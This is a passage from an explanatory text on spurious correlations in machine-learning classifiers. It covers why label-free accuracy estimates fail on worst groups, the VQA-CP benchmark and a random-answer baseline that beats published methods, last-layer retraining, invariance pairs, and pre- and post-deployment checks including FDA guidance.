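Nearly all the methods failed on the three worst groups. A method based on the change in average confidence had a correlation of 0.83 on Waterbirds but −0.75 on the X-rays, so success on one dataset did not predict success on another. A small average error also does not guarantee that a method ranks models correctly. On Camelyon17, agreement gave the most accurate estimates in Baek and colleagues' comparison but ranked Yu and colleagues' models in almost reverse order.

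Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on the worst groups to unstable cues. For instance, networks that associate blond hair with women can be highly confident that a blond man is not blond. The failure disappeared when they made predictions separately for each kind of object in PACS, where no strong unstable cue defines the groups. This supports their explanation but does not show that unstable cues are the cause, because PACS differs from the other datasets in many other ways. The examples in each worst group also share a single correct answer, which violates an assumption of the optimal-transport method. The CelebA group has only 180 photographs, so sampling error makes similar models hard to rank.

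### A test that reverses the usual answers

If unlabelled data cannot reveal the problem, an engineer can build a labelled test in which the suspected cue fails. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) built such a test for visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a photograph. Models could often guess the answer from the first few words of the question. For example, the answer to many "What color is" questions was "white", and to many "Is the" questions it was "yes".

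VQA-CP, short for "changing priors", is a rearrangement of an existing dataset, VQA v2. Questions with the same opening words and the same answer all went into either the training set or the test set. If "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" was in training, "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white" had to be there too. The procedure also ensured that nearly all the words in the test questions and most of the test answers appeared in training. The photographs came from the same collection, so unfamiliar kinds of image should not explain a drop in accuracy.

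| Model | All questions, VQA v2 | All questions, VQA-CP | Yes/no, VQA v2 | Yes/no, VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening words | 32.1% | 8.8% | 64.4% | 19.4% |
| Network that sees only the question | 43.0% | 16.0% | 68.0% | 35.1% |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.0% | 25.0% | 68.9% | 38.4% |
| Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling | 59.7% | 36.3% | 77.9% | 41.0% |

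The last two models see the image, and they still scored below a coin toss on yes/no questions. The opening words had become a reversed cue, as colour does in Colored MNIST. (The simple rule in the first row would score zero on VQA-CP if the human annotators always agreed on the answer.)

Agrawal and colleagues also proposed a model that separates what the image shows from which answers fit the question. For yes/no questions, it looks for the object or property that the question mentions. It scored 58.0% on those questions and 31.3% overall, above the attention network they built it on.

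### Random answers that beat published methods

Over the next few years, researchers reported steadily higher scores on VQA-CP. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found three problems with how they had obtained them:

- Most methods exploited the way the test was built, in some cases by using the fact that common training answers became rare in the test.
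- VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers chose their settings by looking at test accuracy.
- To check accuracy on familiar questions, researchers usually retrained the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced. They were then measuring a different model from the one they had tested on VQA-CP.

Teney and colleagues demonstrated the first problem with a program that uses neither the image nor the full question. It counts the training answers for each set of opening words, inverts their frequencies and draws an answer at random according to the inverted frequencies. If "yes" was right for 80% of the training questions with a given opening, the program answers "yes" 20% of the time and "no" 80% of the time.

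The table compares this program with a standard trained model and two simple variants of that model. One variant is not allowed to give its top answer. The other is trained with an added penalty for favouring the correct answer when each question is paired with a random image. The last column gives accuracy on questions held out from the VQA-CP training set.

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All VQA-CP test questions | Held-out training questions |
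|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best published score in each column | 72.8% | 31.1% | 47.2% | 52.0% | 62.4% |
| Random answers, training frequencies | 25.9% | 9.3% | 2.6% | 10.4% | 37.6% |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 31.8% | 24.4% |
| Standard model | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 64.7% |
| Standard model without its top answer | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 30.9% |
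| Standard model with a random-image penalty | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 55.4% | 54.2% |

The inverted random answers scored higher than every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. They did not score highest overall, because the remaining questions have too many possible answers for guessing to work well.

The random-image penalty had the highest overall score but lowered the score on held-out training questions by 10.5 points. Retraining the model on VQA v2, the usual check, showed a drop of only 2.7 points, so it would have hidden most of this loss. A weaker penalty raised accuracy on the "other" questions from 44.0% to 46.0% with a smaller loss on familiar data, so the penalty may have some real benefit.

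The same trick can work on Colored MNIST. An ERM network with its answers flipped would score higher than a model that reads every digit perfectly, even though the flipped network still relies on colour. A high score on a test whose shift is known in advance therefore does not prove that a model uses the core feature.

Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on familiar and shifted data, and focusing on the "other" questions, which are harder to guess. They suggest that new benchmarks include several kinds and strengths of shift. An engineer could apply this by testing a repaired model on data where the cue has its usual relation to the answer, no relation, or the reverse relation. Flipping the model's answers would help only on the reversed data.

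### Retraining only the last layer

Retraining only the last layer can repair some networks that fail a test. In a typical classifier, this layer computes a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, keep the earlier layers fixed and fit new last-layer weights on a small set of examples in which every group is equally common. The cue does not predict the answer in this set, so the new weights favour the core feature.

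To find out whether networks had learned the core feature at all, researchers trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds and tested it on normal images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
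| Background always matches the bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched background recognised birds well when the background was removed. The network in the last row, trained only on grey backgrounds, could not have learned the background as a cue, yet it did little better on normal images than the network trained with a 95% match. Unfamiliar scenery can therefore cause errors even when a network has not learned an unstable cue.

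The networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped them recognise birds. So Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on joined images like those used to demonstrate simplicity bias, with a simple digit above a harder picture. When the digit always matched the label in training, accuracy on the worst group of mismatched images was 0%. A new last layer still recovered high accuracy for two of the three kinds of harder picture, but not for photographs of cars and trucks, which differed most from the digits in difficulty. When just 1% of the training images were mismatched, the method worked well for all three.

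These results change what simplicity bias seems to mean, because a network can base its answers entirely on the simple cue and still represent the harder feature internally. Kirichenko and colleagues report that retraining the last layer matches or beats the best earlier methods on standard benchmarks, with much less computation. Retraining works better on held-out examples than on the original training data, perhaps because the network has already memorised the exceptions in that data.

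Retraining only the last layer cannot recover information that the network has discarded before that layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) instead trains a new classifier on selected features from all layers, and reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Training with pairs that differ only in the cue

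In *Invariance Pair Guidance*, Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025) train the network to ignore a cue by adding pairs of examples that differ only in that cue, such as the same digit in red and green or the same bird on land and on water. The pairs often amount to less than 3% of the training data. For CelebA, they use an image editor to change the apparent gender of a portrait.

Each training step has two parts. A corrective step brings the network's internal evidence for the two images in a pair closer together, while keeping examples with different labels apart. Without the second requirement, the network could satisfy every pair by treating all images alike. An ordinary step then reduces the classification loss, with a length that depends on $\delta$, the share of pairs for which the network gives two different answers:

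$$\|g_{\text{task}}\| = \alpha\|g_{\text{corr}}\| \ \text{ if } \delta \geq \tau, \qquad \|g_{\text{task}}\| \leq 2\|g_{\text{corr}}\| \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $g_{\text{corr}}$ and $g_{\text{task}}$ are the gradients for the two steps, $\tau$ is a chosen threshold and $\alpha$ is a fraction below 1. If the threshold is 10% and the network changes its answer on 10 of 50 pairs, the correction takes priority. Once it changes its answer on fewer than five, the ordinary step can be up to twice as long as the corrective one.

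Unlike group DRO, the method needs no natural exceptions to the cue. Surner and colleagues report that it worked on coloured digits, on CelebA and on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird. Their convergence proof assumes a convex corrective loss, which neural networks generally do not have. The edited pairs must also be accurate. If an editor darkens a man's hair while changing his apparent gender, the network learns to ignore part of the core feature, hair colour.

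The repairs differ mainly in what the user must know to apply them. The table also includes methods that train one network, find the examples it misclassifies and give those examples more weight when training a second.

| Repair | What the user must know about the cue | Examples or labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | What the cue is | Cue labels for all training examples, including some exceptions |
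| Invariant risk minimisation | Which sources differ in the strength of the cue | Labelled data from several sources |
| Retraining the last layer | What the cue is | A small labelled set with equal groups |
| Invariance pairs | What the cue is and how to change nothing else | A small set of matched pairs |
| Giving more weight to misclassified examples | Nothing during training | Exceptions in the training data, and usually a validation set rich in rare groups |

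Even the last method usually depends on someone knowing the cue, because researchers tune such methods on validation data with many examples from the rare groups, as Kirichenko and colleagues note. An engineer who has never suspected that the model relies on the background would not know how to assemble that data.

### Checks before and after deployment

A small number of labels from the new source can expose a complete reversal. If a classifier's true accuracy there is 17%, the chance that it gets at least 10 of 20 random cases right is about one in 1,400. Failures in a rare group are much harder to find. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images, so a random sample would need about 1,700 images to include 20 of them. Searching for such cases directly takes less work, but only if the engineer knows what to look for.

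*External validation*, which tests a model at a site that supplied no training data, can reveal cues that differ between sites, such as the metal tokens on X-rays. It can miss cues that work everywhere, such as chest drains, and it reveals little about how the model will perform if a hospital later changes its scanners. Reporting results by subgroup can expose a failure that the average hides, if someone has recorded the relevant attribute and the group is large enough. Patient records usually include age and sex but may not mention a chest drain.

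Monitoring after deployment has the same limits as label-free prediction. A change in the inputs can reveal a new scanner or an unfamiliar group of patients, but it doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen. Simple statistics can also miss a reversal. In Colored MNIST, about half the images are red before and after the change, so a classifier that relies on colour still predicts "1" about half the time. Comparing predictions with later outcomes is more reliable, but the outcomes may take months to arrive, and the model can influence them, as live sepsis alerts may do.

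In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical AI models as devices. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers test on data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients. It also recommends reporting results by subgroup and, where appropriate, providing a plan for monitoring performance after release. Under separate guidance on updates, finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

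Such guidance is not binding, and its value against unstable cues depends on which groups a manufacturer examines. The manufacturer of a pneumothorax detector, for example, would need to report accuracy separately for images with and without a chest drain, not only by hospital and age group.
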